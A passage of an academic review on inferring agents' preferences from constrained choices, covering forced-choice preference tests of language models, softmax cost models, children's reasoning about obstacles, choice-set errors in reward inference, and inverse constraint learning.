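Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, on two rating scales. The four-point scale required it to favour one country, and the result was again a hierarchy. The five-point scale added a midpoint labelled "No preference", which GPT-4o chose in every comparison, so all the countries came out equal.

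GPT-4o still had two options on the four-point scale, so its answers give some information about its preferences, unlike the agent's trip to B when a wall left it no other choice. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option can't easily explain the hierarchy. But we can't tell from a forced answer whether the model has a strong preference or a slight leaning that only shows when it has to answer, so calling the hierarchy a deep bias assumes that the preference is strong.

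Khan and colleagues conclude that the format of the question largely creates such preferences. That conclusion may be too strong, because the premise about likelihood also applies to the neutral answer. "No preference" is evidence of indifference only if a model with a preference would be less likely to give that answer than a model without one. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking human lives, so a biased model and an unbiased one might both give the neutral answer every time.

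*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for this suspicion in tests of social bias. A typical question asks whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher and gives no other information. When the models could give a neutral answer, they chose between the two people less often, but the choices they did make were still heavily skewed. Their answers were also far from an even split when they were told to choose at random. The skew can be measured only if a model gives some non-neutral answers, and GPT-4o gave none on the five-point scale.

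A neutral option can help separate strong preferences from weak ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. They then compared each model's ranking with the one implied by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time. Rankings built from the remaining answers generally matched the choices in the dilemmas better than rankings built from abstract questions without a neutral option. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

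When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation instead fell, to around zero or below for many models. Some models were neutral so often that too few comparisons were left to connect the 16 values. The rankings may therefore have been too sparse to compare, so the low correlation is weak evidence that the models act against their stated values.

Wang and colleagues made the choice more consequential by having each model carry out the task it picked. The models often passed over questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, which the paper describes as avoidance. But the models had to pick one of the two questions, so the results show only which they chose more often. A model might have been willing to answer both, or might have declined both if it could. Offering "neither" with every pair would help to tell these cases apart, because each question could then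 be compared with doing nothing as well as with the other questions.

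## What counts as out of reach

When walls enclose A on every side, an observer can't tell from the agent's trip to B which object it prefers. Most obstacles are less absolute. A woman who usually has lunch at one café might go to another because hers has closed down, roadworks have doubled the walk, the door is locked and she would have to ring for the owner, she doesn't know it has reopened, or her employer has banned staff from eating there. An observer should draw different conclusions from these cases, even though she ends up at the second café in all of them.

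The table shows what an observer should do when an agent that usually goes to A goes to B instead. It assumes that the observer knows about the obstacle and that the agent had to go to A or B.

| Obstacle | Should the observer remove A? | What the trip to B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot get to A, and knows it | Yes | Nothing about A against B |
| Getting to A costs more than usual | No, but A becomes less likely | The agent does not prefer A by enough to pay the extra cost |
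| A barrier surrounds A, but the agent can remove it | No, but removing the barrier adds to the cost | The agent does not prefer A by enough to remove the barrier |
| The agent could get to A but doesn't know it | Yes | Nothing about A against B |
| The agent could get to A, but a rule forbids it | Only if the agent would never break the rule | The agent respects the rule, or does not want A enough to break it |

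### Removal as the limit of a rising cost

A rule that takes cost into account agrees with the FEASIBILIZE step about walls, but lowers A's probability gradually. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, define the utility of a plan as the reward of the state it leads to minus the cost of the action. If the agent picks its goal by a softmax over utilities, then

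$$P(\text{goal} = g) = \frac{e^{\beta (r_g - c_g)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta (r_j - c_j)}}$$

where *r* is the reward of each object and *c* is the cost of getting it. When every object costs the same, the costs cancel and the probabilities are those in θ. Now suppose that A, and only A, becomes more expensive by an amount *k*. Its weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−βk), and the probabilities become

$$P(A) = \frac{\theta_A e^{-\beta k}}{\theta_A e^{-\beta k} + 1 - \theta_A}, \qquad P(g) = \frac{\theta_g}{\theta_A e^{-\beta k} + 1 - \theta_A}$$

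for every other object *g*. As *k* grows without limit, A's probability goes to zero and every other object's goes to θ_g/(1 − θ_A), which is the renormalised distribution. An unreachable object is therefore one with an infinite cost. The limit divides A's share in proportion only because the softmax obeys the choice axiom.

For the agent with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, and with β set to 1, the odds fall as follows:

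| Extra cost of A | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.77 |
| 2.2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 to 16 | 0.06 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The odds are even when the cost is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, divided by β. An observer therefore generally needs to know β to predict from the length of a detour which goal the agent will choose. At the lowest β that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow, 0.2, A would have to be 11 steps further away before the agent was as likely to choose B. At their highest, 0.8, fewer than three steps would be enough. Both figures assume that the agent weighs costs as carefully when it picks a goal as when it picks a step, but an agent could easily be much more careful about one than the other.

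The same formula shows what the observer can infer. Suppose an agent never makes mistakes, and reaching A takes *k* more effort than reaching B. If the agent goes to B, it values A above B by at most *k*, and if it goes to A, it values A above B by at least *k*. When a wall blocks A, *k* is infinite, so the observer learns nothing about the agent's preference from seeing it go to B.

With a softmax the cap becomes soft. Suppose the observer knows that the agent prefers A to B, and thinks it equally likely that the margin is 1, 3 or 5. The agent then goes to B. With β at 1, the observer's beliefs depend on what A would have cost:

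| Extra cost of A | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| 3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Infinite | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When A costs 3 more, an observer who treats the trip as a free choice will be too sure that the preference is mild. An observer who treats A as unreachable will learn nothing from the trip, even though it should make a strong preference much less likely. But at a cost of 10, the observer should hold the same beliefs, to the nearest per cent, as if a wall blocked A. So the observer doesn't have to settle whether an option is strictly impossible, as long as its cost far exceeds any preference the agent could plausibly have.

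All this requires the observer to know how hard the action is for the person. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that if someone climbs a wall to get a cookie, we learn only that the cookie was worth the climb to her. She may love cookies and find climbing hard, or like them mildly and find it easy.

### Barriers the agent can remove

An object behind a locked barrier is still within reach if the agent can get the key. The key-and-lock task in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* tests whether an observer understands this. In the familiarisation trials, a green barrier surrounds the only object. The agent fetches a key and puts it into a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent goes to the object.

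The ninth trial varies the barrier. One pair of videos has no barrier, and another has a barrier that doesn't block the object. In both pairs, going straight to the object should be less surprising than fetching the key. In the remaining pair, the agent goes to the key in both videos, which makes sense only in the one where the barrier blocks the object. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system from the earlier comparison judged correctly.

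| Ninth trial | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Behaviour cloning, MLP | Behaviour cloning, RNN | Video prediction, RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Barrier in an irrelevant place | 97.0 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Barrier around the object in one video | 99.7 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The Bayesian model treats picking up a key and using it as ordinary actions, each with a cost of 1, so it needs no special rule for keys. Its lowest-cost plan starts with the key when a locked barrier surrounds the object and skips the key when nothing is in the way. The networks seem to have learned to predict that the agent will head directly for the object. This rule works when there is no barrier, but it can't distinguish two videos in which the agent goes to the key. Their training may be part of the reason, because the training videos with keys always put the barrier around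 the agent, never around the object.

In these videos, the black barriers are fixed and the green ones can open, so their colour matters. An observer who looked only for a closed line around the object would treat them alike.

This task has only one object, so it doesn't test whether the agent would still choose A when A is locked and B is open. The two rules give different probabilities for that choice. Suppose the agent prefers A at odds of 9 to 1, the objects are equally far away, and unlocking A takes six extra actions (four steps, picking up the key and using it). FEASIBILIZE leaves the probability of choosing A at 0.9, because a plan exists. The cost rule subtracts 6 from A's utility, which lowers the probability to 0.73 if β is 0.2 and to 0.07 if β is 0.8. An experiment could test which rule observers follow by adding a second, open object to the key-and-lock videos and moving the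 key further away from trial to trial.

### What the agent knows and what it may take

So far the agent has known its options. If it hasn't noticed a gap in the wall, A is in the reachable set but the agent won't consider it. The options an agent chooses among are its choice set, and an observer should renormalise over this set. An agent that goes to B because it doesn't know A is available reveals nothing about its preference between A and B, even though it could have reached A with no effort. Conversely, an agent that hasn't noticed a wall blocking A still has A in its choice set and will set off towards it.

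Ignorance can also be partial. Someone may know that a toy is in a locked box and have five keys, but not know which one fits. She would need three tries on average to open the box, so the observer should treat the toy as something that takes effort to get. If she looks at the keys once and leaves the toy in the box, that is weak evidence that she doesn't badly want it.

Forbidden options raise a harder problem because agents differ in how they treat rules. If the agent sees breaking a rule as only a matter of paying a fine, the fine is a cost like any other. If the agent would never break the rule, the observer should treat the option as unavailable. The observer usually doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and has to infer both how the agent treats the rule and what it prefers from a single choice.

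Suppose a sign forbids taking A. Half of all agents always obey signs, and the other half ignore them. An agent that ignores the sign goes to the option it favours nine times in ten. The observer initially thinks this agent is equally likely to favour A or B, then sees it go to B. An agent that favours A does this with probability 0.55 (always if it obeys signs, one time in ten if it doesn't), and an agent that favours B does it with probability 0.95. The observer should now give a probability of 0.37 that the agent favours A. Without the sign, the figure would be 0.10, and if everyone obeyed signs, it would stay at 0.50. Seeing the agent go to B also raises the probability that it obeys signs from 0.50 to 0.67. To tell whether the agent favours B or was obeying the sign, the observer could watch whether it obeys signs in front of other things.

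### How children allow for costs

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether five- and six-year-olds consider effort when judging what someone prefers. A puppet, Ernie, chose between a banana and a slice of watermelon. When both were on a box 30 centimetres high, he took the banana. When the experimenter moved the banana to a 62-centimetre box, which Ernie could climb only slowly and out of breath, he took the watermelon. (The fruits were swapped for some children.) Ernie had chosen each fruit once, so a child who only counted his choices would see no preference. Of 16 children, 12 said Ernie liked the banana more. In a control group, the fruit lay on the table next to the boxes, so its position didn't change the effort needed to reach it, and 7 of 16 children gave the corresponding answer.

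The evidence is modest. Twelve out of 16 is significant only on a one-sided test, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p about 0.15).

The result fits equally well whether children treat the tall box as out of reach or only as harder to reach. A child who thought the tall box was out of reach would ignore the second choice and answer "banana" because of the first. To show that children treat effort as a matter of degree, an experimenter would have to vary the height of the box and ask how much more Ernie likes the banana.

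If an agent passes over A only when its extra cost exceeds their preference for it, an observer who knows the preference can infer the cost from the choice. The team's journal article, *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, proposes that children distinguish costs that are the same for everyone from costs that depend on the agent. In the experiment that tests this, Cookie Monster prefers cookies to crackers, and Grover likes both equally. Each takes a cookie when both treats are on a short box, and a cracker when the cookie is on a tall one. The experimenter says that one of them cannot climb the tall box and asks which.

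The puppets have behaved identically, but only Cookie Monster has given up something he prefers, so he is more likely to be the one who can't climb. Twelve of 16 children chose him, and 13 of another 16 chose Grover when he had the preference. Together, these results are much harder to attribute to chance than those of the first experiment.

The children could also set up an informative choice themselves. When the experimenter asked them where to put the two treats to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favourite on the tall box. The other arrangement would have been useless, because the puppet would have taken its favourite from the short box whether or not it could climb.

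### Different obstacles, different judgements

Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, compared several kinds of constraint. Children heard stories in which someone took a worse toy instead of a better one. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to say that the person preferred the worse toy when she took it than when she took neither. In the second experiment, children aged five and older tended not to infer a preference when a physical obstacle kept the person from the better toy. The abstract's phrase "less likely to avoid inferring a preference" seems to mean the opposite, but this must be a slip. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2023), in *Emphasizing others’ persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults*, describe the result as an adult-like understanding of constraints by the age of five.

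In the third experiment, people didn't apply one general idea of constraint. Five- and six-year-olds allowed for physical obstacles and for ownership, but had trouble seeing why the person's lack of knowledge mattered. Adults allowed for physical obstacles and lack of knowledge, but not for ownership.

The children's difficulty is understandable, because allowing for ignorance means working out which options the person thinks they have. The adults' response to ownership is more surprising. They may have thought that a person who really wanted someone else's toy would have asked for it, so ownership was only a small obstacle. The children may have treated ownership as an absolute ban. Both views are reasonable, and which is right depends on how people in the story treat each other's property.

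An option can also be absent altogether. *The Child as Econometrician* describes an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box. The box held either only discs, half discs and half plastic flowers, or 18 per cent discs and 82 per cent flowers. Three- and four-year-olds then picked the toy they thought the squirrel liked from a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder, and did this twice with different toys. Out of two choices, they picked the toy the squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times when the box held only that toy, 1.29 times when it made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent. The children treated the same five picks as stronger evidence of a preference when the squirrel had passed over more of the other toy.

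If children had learned nothing from a box of only discs and had guessed among the three toys, the first figure should have been about 0.67 rather than 0.96. Some children may have taken an uninformative choice as evidence. They may also have picked the toy because they had just seen the puppet handle it five times.

### Constraints that fade from notice

Older children make this mistake more often than these results would suggest, especially when the constraint never changes. In *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022) told 133 children aged 5 to 12 about three girls on their first day at three different schools. A teacher told each girl to pick one toy. Some children heard that the last girl, Cody, was too small to reach a second toy on a tall shelf, and others heard that the shelf held only one toy. Half the children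 first heard about two girls with the same constraint as Cody, and half first heard about two girls who could reach both toys.

The researchers asked children whether the toy Cody took was the one she liked more. In *How barriers become invisible*, their later article on the same experiment, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) counted an answer as correct if the child declined to infer a preference and gave the constraint as the reason.

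With the tall shelf, 38 per cent of children were correct about the first constrained girl, but only 11 per cent about the third. Among five- to eight-year-olds, the figure dropped from 24 per cent to zero. Children were more likely to answer correctly if they first heard about two unconstrained girls, so they hadn't simply lost interest by the third story. With one toy, the share who were correct was 27 per cent for both the first and third constrained girls.

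The scoring makes these percentages look low, because a child could understand the constraint but not mention it. It also affects the conclusions about age. The 2022 paper scored whether children inferred a preference separately from whether they mentioned the constraint, and found that the contrast with unconstrained girls helped older children more. The 2024 article used the combined score and found no such age difference. The drop over the three trials seems more reliable, because Amemiya and colleagues report the same overall pattern when they analyse the two parts of the score separately.

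Under the argument about constrained choices, the single toy should have been the easiest case, but few children answered correctly. A picture of the second toy appeared on the screen only when the researchers asked about it. The researchers suggest that children who see only one option may assume that people like what they have. Adults in the candy experiment did not have this trouble when there was only one bag.

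The tall shelf is harder to classify. In the story, Cody cannot reach it, and children had to confirm this before they answered. But the researchers describe the toy as hard to access, and some children who inferred a preference said that she could have asked the teacher for help. If so, the toy on the shelf was harder to get but not out of reach. Suppose Cody is equally likely to prefer either toy, by 1 unit of utility, and having to ask for help subtracts 2 units. With β at 1, her taking the nearer toy raises the probability that she prefers it from 0.50 to 0.57. A child who thinks of the shelf this way and has to answer yes or no has a slight reason to say yes.

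Stereotypes can make children less likely to take constraints into account when they judge a choice. *Stereotypes Decrease Children’s Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* reports a study of 246 children aged 5 to 10, most of whom took a choice as evidence of a preference whether or not it was constrained. Nine- and ten-year-olds did so more for stereotypical choices, such as a girl playing with a doll, than for neutral ones, while five- and six-year-olds did so to a similar extent for both.

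The older children may still have understood the choice correctly. A child who already believes that girls like dolls will say that this girl likes the doll, and a constrained choice gives the child no reason to change that belief. The stereotype may be wrong, but the child would give the same answer if the girl had made no choice. Asking the children what the girl likes before they see her choose would show how much of their judgement came from the choice.

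### Essays, effort and giving up

Adults sometimes ignore constraints too. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had people read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Readers inferred that the essay reflected the writer's own opinion, even when they knew that the writer had been told which side to take. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for this tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character instead of the situation.

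It may not be an error to infer that someone asked to write a pro-Castro essay supports Castro, if the writer could have refused. According to Amemiya and colleagues, Walker and colleagues suggested in 2015 that readers may reason that the writer could have chosen not to hand the essay in. But when few people would refuse, writing the essay is only weak evidence of support. For example, if 10 per cent of Castro's opponents and 1 per cent of his supporters would refuse to write in his favour, a finished essay raises the probability that its author supports him from 50 per cent to only 52. A reader needs another reason, such as how persuasive the essay is, to be much more confident than that.

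If this explanation is right, people should infer more from a constrained choice after learning that others have overcome the constraint. Amemiya and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 124 children and 135 university students. Some heard about two small girls who jump for a better toy on a tall shelf and get it. Others heard about girls who jump and fail, girls who take the worse toy without trying, or girls who can reach both toys and choose the worse one. Everyone then judged Cody, who cannot reach the better ball and takes the worse one without trying.

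| Participants and Cody's obstacle | After stories about trying | After stories without trying |
|---|---|---|
| Children, tall shelf | 61–71% | 23–42% |
| Adults, tall shelf | 46–53% | 6–9% |
| Adults, locked box and unknown key | 47–67% | 13–20% |

The figures show how many said Cody liked the worse ball more. The last row comes from another 120 students, who heard the same shelf stories but judged Cody when the better ball was in a locked box and she didn't know which key opened it. So the effect doesn't depend on participants assuming Cody had learned from the other girls that she was allowed to jump.

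Failed attempts had about the same effect as successful ones, which counts against the idea that people were responding to evidence that the constraint could be overcome. But each group had only about 30 people, and for the children, the confidence interval includes up to a fourfold difference between the two kinds of story in the odds of inferring a preference. Participants' judgements were also unrelated to whether they thought the toy was "a little hard" or "really hard" to get, but a two-point scale would detect only large differences in perceived difficulty.

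Amemiya and colleagues propose instead that people learn from such stories to expect visible effort whenever someone wants something, and so treat Cody's lack of effort as evidence that she doesn't want the better ball, however hard it would be to get. This would explain why failures work as well as successes.

By the cost rule, if Cody could have tried a few keys and didn't, she probably didn't want the better ball enough to make the effort, but she could still prefer it. Her choice therefore gives participants little support for concluding that she likes the worse ball more. The low figures without persistence stories don't prove that participants reasoned correctly, because the better ball was more colourful, and a participant who thought everyone would prefer it would also answer no. Asking participants for a probability both before and after Cody's choice would show how much the choice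 changed their beliefs.

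## When the observer does not know what was available

A shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper pack, which has more peanuts. A robot watching her assumes she saw both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce choice-set errors, in which the observer is wrong about the options the agent was choosing among.

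The error enters through the formula the robot uses to interpret the purchase. Write *r* for a possible reward function, *c* for the agent's choice and *C* for the choice set the observer assumes. Then

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(r) \times \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

This is Bayes' rule with a softmax likelihood. The softmax denominator sums over every option in *C*, so the observer has to assume a choice set before it can infer anything. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the list of feasible actions is part of the analyst's starting problem.

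Suppose β is 1 and the robot assigns equal probability to the shopper valuing the flashy pack 2 units more than the cheap one and 2 units less. If *C* contains both packs, her purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability that she prefers it from 0.50 to 0.88. If *C* contains only the flashy pack she noticed, the probability stays at 0.50.

### Five kinds of choice-set error

Freedman and colleagues label each error with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the agent could choose the best option across both sets, and B if only the observer's set contains that option. The number is 1 if the observer leaves out some of the agent's options, 2 if it adds options the agent did not have, and 3 if it does both. B1 cannot occur, because an observer that only leaves options out has no options the agent lacks. In the examples below, the agent likes option A best, then option B, then option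 C.

| Class | Agent's choice set | Observer's assumption | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| A2 | A, B | A, B, C | A |
| A3 | A, B | A, C | A |
| B2 | B, C | A, B, C | B |
| B3 | B, C | A, B | B |

If the best option is in the agent's set but not in the set the observer assumes, the agent takes it and the observer sees a choice it thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues leave this case out because the observer can tell it made an error, and they recommend that a robot then fall back on some safe default behaviour.

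Suppose the observer has missed a wall that keeps the agent from reaching A. If the agent prefers A, this is a B2 error, because the observer wrongly counts the agent's preferred goal among its options. If the agent prefers B, it is an A2 error, and the observer is right to take the trip to B as a sign that the agent likes B. So an observer who suspects it has missed a wall can't tell how serious the mistake is without knowing the preference it is trying to infer.

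To measure the harm from assuming the wrong choice set, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a program how to cross a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The person's reward depended on reaching the goal, the lava along the path and the number of steps. The program knew the value of the goal but had to infer the other two weights. For each class, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets, six on each of four grids, from the paths that would be best under at least one reward function. The program interpreted the same demonstration twice, once with the person's true choice set and once with the wrong one, and then acted on each conclusion. Regret is the true reward it lost by using the wrong set. Regret can be negative, because the wrong set sometimes leads the program to weights closer to the person's real ones.

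The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to what the program did. Mean regret was within 0.04 of zero for the three A classes, 0.228 for B2 and 2.059 for B3. The worst B3 case had a regret of 24.7, half the total for the class, and without it the mean would be about 1.07. With 24 pairs per class, the B2 and B3 means are both less than two standard errors above zero. The case for treating B3 as the most dangerous class therefore depends more on how its worst errors arise than on its mean regret.

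### How an error can reverse the inference

An observer infers the opposite of the agent's true preferences when the agent's choice is the worst of the options the observer thinks were available. In one of the grid examples, the person considers only two poor paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The program assumes that the person could also have taken several shorter paths with even less lava, so it infers that the person wants a long walk through as much lava as possible.

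The B2 and B3 rows of the table show why the second kind is worse. Suppose the observer initially considers all six rankings of A, B and C equally likely and knows that the agent makes no mistakes. In the B2 row, only the two rankings that put B first remain possible after the agent goes to B. The observer is wrong to think that B beats A, but right that B beats C. In the B3 row, the observer thinks C was unavailable, so it cannot infer from the trip that B beats C. A third ranking therefore also remains possible, with C first, B second and A last. This is the reverse of the true ranking, and its probability has risen from 1/6 to 1/3.

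Freedman and colleagues point out that a B2 error cannot produce the worst case if the agent had at least two options, because the observer's set also includes whatever the agent turned down, which is worse than what it took. A wall that leaves only B does not meet this condition, so the modest B2 average is not reassuring in that case. The agent turned nothing down, so B is the worst option in the observer's set, and the observer updates directly away from the truth, as it did when it ignored the wall on trial after trial.

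Habits of thought can cause the same problem as walls. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the place to stop. The program treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also included a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The person never considered that path and so demonstrated a long one through lava. The program wrongly inferred that they had considered the lava-free path and rejected it, resulting in a regret of 0.666.

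### Whether to assume a large choice set

Freedman and colleagues prove that the regret from choice-set errors averages zero under two conditions. First, the agent must make the same choice from its true set as it would from the set the observer assumes. Second, the errors must be symmetric, meaning that each pair of true and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Let R(X) be the reward the observer earns after interpreting the choice with set X. If the agent's set is X and the observer assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). If the sets are swapped, it is R(Y) − R(X). These two cases are equally likely, so their regrets cancel out on average. Swapping the sets in an A1 error gives an A2 error, which is why their mean regrets in the simulations were exactly opposite, at 0.04 and −0.04.

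A blocked favourite violates the first condition, because the agent would go to A from one set and to B from the other. The symmetry is doubtful too, because someone watching from a distance may often miss a locked door but seldom imagine one that isn't there. Errors that mostly run in one direction don't cancel, and even symmetric errors cancel only over many cases. Regret in classes A1 and A2 had a standard deviation of 0.49, so single errors could still help or hurt.

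From these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set. This makes B3 errors less likely and A2 errors, which helped slightly on average, more likely. The advice is sound against B3. In the table's example, adding C to the observer's set turns the error into B2 and restores the correct conclusion that B beats C. But it does nothing about A, and the average benefit of 0.04 from A2 errors is too small to matter much. If the main risk is that the agent's favourite was out of reach, a larger set makes matters worse. The observer who overlooks the wall on the ninth trial errs by assuming the larger set.

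An observer can instead assign a probability to each possible choice set and infer the set along with the preference. Suppose the agent goes to A nine times in ten when A is open and otherwise goes to B, and an unseen wall blocks A on one trial in ten, which forces the agent to go to B. When the observer sees the agent go to B, the probability that a wall blocked A is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. The observer should therefore give the trip only about half the weight of a free choice.

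### Unreachable or merely disliked

That calculation depends on the observer already knowing that the agent likes A. If the agent has gone to B on every trial so far, the observer can't tell from those trips whether it prefers B or can't get to A.

Suppose the observer has seen ten trips, all to B, and has a flat prior over the agent's preference. If a wall blocks A, ten trips to B are certain. If A is open, their probability averages 1/11 over the possible preferences. The evidence therefore favours a wall by 11 to 1. An observer who initially thought a wall 50 per cent likely would now be 92 per cent sure of one, but an observer who started at 1 per cent would be only 10 per cent sure. The trips barely distinguish a wall from a strong preference for B, however, because an agent that picks B 99 times in a hundred when A is open would make all ten with probability 0.90.

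*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no amount of data from a fixed environment removes the ambiguity between rewards that fit the same behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the observer can change the reward of any event the agent's behaviour has no chance of producing and still predict the same behaviour. Reaching A when it is behind a wall is such an event.

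In constraint inference, the observer assumes the reward and infers which options were missing, which reverses the usual problem of inferring the reward from known options. An early version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), aimed to recover a constraint shared by several tasks, such as a car having to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The usual statistical treatment comes from Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It starts with a model of what people would do if nothing were forbidden, in which the probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward. Forbidding a square removes every path through it and renormalises the probabilities of the rest, as the FEASIBILIZE step does with goals. The program then searches for the constraints that make the observed paths most probable.

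Suppose people crossing an empty room would take the middle path with probability 0.6, the left with probability 0.3 and the right with probability 0.1. Ten people cross, and all go left. Forbidding the middle path raises each person's probability of going left from 0.3 to 0.75 and makes the ten crossings about 9,500 times as likely. The program has good reason to infer an obstacle in the middle. But forbidding the right path as well raises the probability from 0.75 to 1 and makes the crossings about another 18 times as likely, even though only one person in four would have gone right with the middle closed.

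Forbidding something nobody did can only raise the likelihood, so with no further restriction the best explanation is that everything people didn't do was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry discuss three remedies. The first is to have the program choose from a list of plausible constraints. The second is to penalise each constraint it adds, which is how *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the method. The third, which Scobee and Sastry use, is to add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold.

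Scobee and Sastry set the threshold at 0.1 on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted paths are from the observed ones. If a share *p* of the predicted paths would cross a square that nobody crossed, forbidding it improves the fit by −ln(1 − *p*). At a threshold of 0.1, the program therefore forbids any unvisited square that more than about 9.5 per cent of predicted paths would cross. In the example it would forbid the right path too. Observing more people doesn't change the improvement in fit, but it makes the program wrong less often. Ten people would all miss a square at the 9.5 per cent limit by chance about 37 per cent of the time, and a hundred people would do so about once in 22,000 times. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, false alarms became rarer as they added demonstrations.

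They also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. The program divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from people who had crossed the same space before the obstacle was there. It correctly placed an obstacle in the centre, but it also marked three free squares as blocked. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it had already marked were enough to explain why nobody walked there. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom right-hand corner would want to move that way, so the ban did not affect behaviour.

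Newer methods have the same problem. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tried to learn constraints and preferences together. They simulated two kinds of agent on a small grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter the water. They gave the program ten unlabelled paths from each kind, shuffled together. The program alternated between sorting the paths into two groups, estimating each group's preferences, and marking unvisited squares as forbidden when this improved the fit. It recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several ordinary squares, including one near the top right, only because neither kind of agent had gone there.

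Shah and colleagues say that the threshold is arguably the most critical setting. If it requires too much evidence, the program misses real walls, and if it requires too little, the program marks squares as walls when the agents merely disliked them. Their experiment doesn't show that any threshold can distinguish walls from disliked squares. Both kinds of agent disliked water and were also unable to enter it, so a program that confused dislike with a wall would have given the same answer about the water.

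### Evidence that separates the two

Observing several agents with different tastes is more informative than observing one agent for longer. After one agent's ten trips to B, the observer who expects a wall in one case out of a hundred was 10 per cent sure there was one. If the same agent makes 20 more trips to B, the probability of a wall rises to 24 per cent. If two other agents with unrelated preferences make ten trips each, all to B, it rises to 93 per cent. One agent may well have an unusual dislike of A, but it would be a coincidence for all three to share it. This reasoning fails if the dislike has a common cause, such as a bad smell on the path.

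Observing agents with different tasks helps for a similar reason. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, found that constraint learning typically forbids everything the expert did not do, and they counter this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share constraints. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If nobody opens a cupboard while making a sandwich, it may be locked or may only hold things the sandwich doesn't need. Seeing someone open it while clearing the table shows that it isn't locked.

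Variety in the data seems to matter more than modelling it. Shah and colleagues reran their method 50 times on mixed paths from the two kinds of agent, both with two groups and with everyone in a single group. With two groups, 87 per cent of the squares it marked as forbidden were forbidden, against 86 per cent with one, and it found 96 per cent of the forbidden squares instead of 94. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. The method benefited because grass-lovers and rock-lovers crossed different parts of the grid, whether or not it modelled them as separate groups.

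Knowing what the agent wants helps the observer most directly. If the observer knows that the agent picks A nine times in ten when it can, ten trips in a row to B would have a probability of one in ten billion if no wall blocked A. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds on this idea with a program that learns how a machine moves from an expert's demonstrations. The program generates nearby paths that would have earned more reward, and treats the expert's not taking them as evidence that they were forbidden. Earlier methods often needed examples of behaviour that might break the constraint, which are dangerous to collect with a real robot. In simulated control tasks, the new method used only safe demonstrations and recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

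The method also uses constrained optimisation, which shows precisely what a single path can reveal. On a best path, each limit has a multiplier, a number that measures how much reward the agent would gain if the limit were relaxed slightly. The multiplier is zero wherever the path stays clear of the limit. So a path provides direct evidence of a limit only where the two touch, as when someone walks along the edge of an obstacle. But the main method, like that of Scobee and Sastry, assumes the reward is known. If the expert avoided a faster route because it was noisy, and the reward function didn't include noise, the program would infer a barrier.

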